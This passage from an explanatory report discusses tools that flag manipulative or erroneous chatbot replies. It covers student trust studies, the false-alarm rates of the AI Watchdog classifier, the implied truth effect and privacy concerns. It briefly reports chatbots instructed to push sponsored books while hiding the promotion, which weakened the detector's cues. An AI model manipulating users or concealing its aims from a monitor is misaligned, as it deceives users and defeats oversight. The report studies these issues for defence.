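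| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students distrust ChatGPT in general, because students would then have accepted less of its wrong advice too. But they did accept somewhat less of it, and with so few students, the true reduction could be as large as about 27 points. So general distrust fits the results fairly well. The study is also better evidence about errors than about persuasion, since nobody had instructed ChatGPT to mislead the students.

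Practice may help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they evaluated AI answers and improved prompts. Two days later, 116 students solved science problems with a chatbot. After a poor prompt, those who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those who hadn't. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and excluded 27 students who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop didn't cover sycophancy or checking facts against other sources.

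### False alarms, misses and warning fatigue

Most replies that a tool checks will be harmless if it monitors every conversation, so even a fairly low error rate can produce many false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, AI Watchdog's classifier flagged about 87 percent of the scripted manipulative replies and about 23 percent of the others. Few of the flags on those other replies were justified, since the people who checked a sample of the conversations found manipulation in only 2 percent of the supposedly neutral replies.

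The table applies these rates to 1,000 replies. The first row matches the experiment, and the others show what would happen if manipulation were rarer.

| Manipulative replies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 | 312 | 45 | 145 | 68% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 204 | 30% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 222 | 7% |

If one reply in 50 were manipulative, about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the tool would have to flag fewer than 2 percent of harmless replies. Newer AI models may well manage this for obvious tactics. Subtle tactics are harder to detect because people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

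People also pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, according to research on computer security, although changing the warning's appearance slows this decline. Nobody knows how quickly people would start ignoring a barking-dog warning, since both experiments lasted a single session.

Errors by these tools can mislead users as well as waste their attention. Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, gave 34 people a smartwatch that vibrated when a video contained a false claim. The watch helped them tell true claims from false ones, but they relied on it too much when it missed a false claim or flagged a true one. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility ratings even when they had been right and the AI was wrong. In Hartwig and colleagues' experiment, the benefits of fact-checks and indicators disappeared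 when they made mistakes.

Missed cases are a particular danger because people can take the lack of a warning as approval. Hartwig and colleagues describe this as the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false posts make the posts without warnings seem more accurate. Similarly, a user whose tool has flagged two hotel recommendations may trust an unflagged third more than they would have without the tool.

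### Trusting the detector

The detector is also an AI that influences the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a tool "a second layer of persuasion" and point out that someone with other motives could use it to steer people. For example, a company could make its dog bark only at competitors' products. Users may be slow to suspect this because the dog looks like their helper. The researchers used a well-meant persuasion tactic themselves when they chose a friendly animal, partly because cute images seem to attract attention and encourage careful behavior.

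The tool also has to read everything the user writes. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82 percent of people considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that monitored many conversations could learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore want the detector to run on the user's device, and they want independent auditors to check it. Their prototype ran on a server, but anyone can download its classifier, so a local version is possible.

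The company behind a chatbot knows its instructions and could report them accurately, as DISARM did, but it has little reason to expose its own manipulation. An independent tool has no such conflict of interest, but it has to infer the chatbot's aim from the text. AI Watchdog's classifier, for example, looked for longer or warmer descriptions of one option as signs of brand bias. In the book experiment, chatbots instructed to hide their promotion made these differences smaller and still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone did.

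An independent tool would handle this problem better if it had access to the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's proposal for binding, auditable statements of intent could provide that access, at least for aims that a company has written down.
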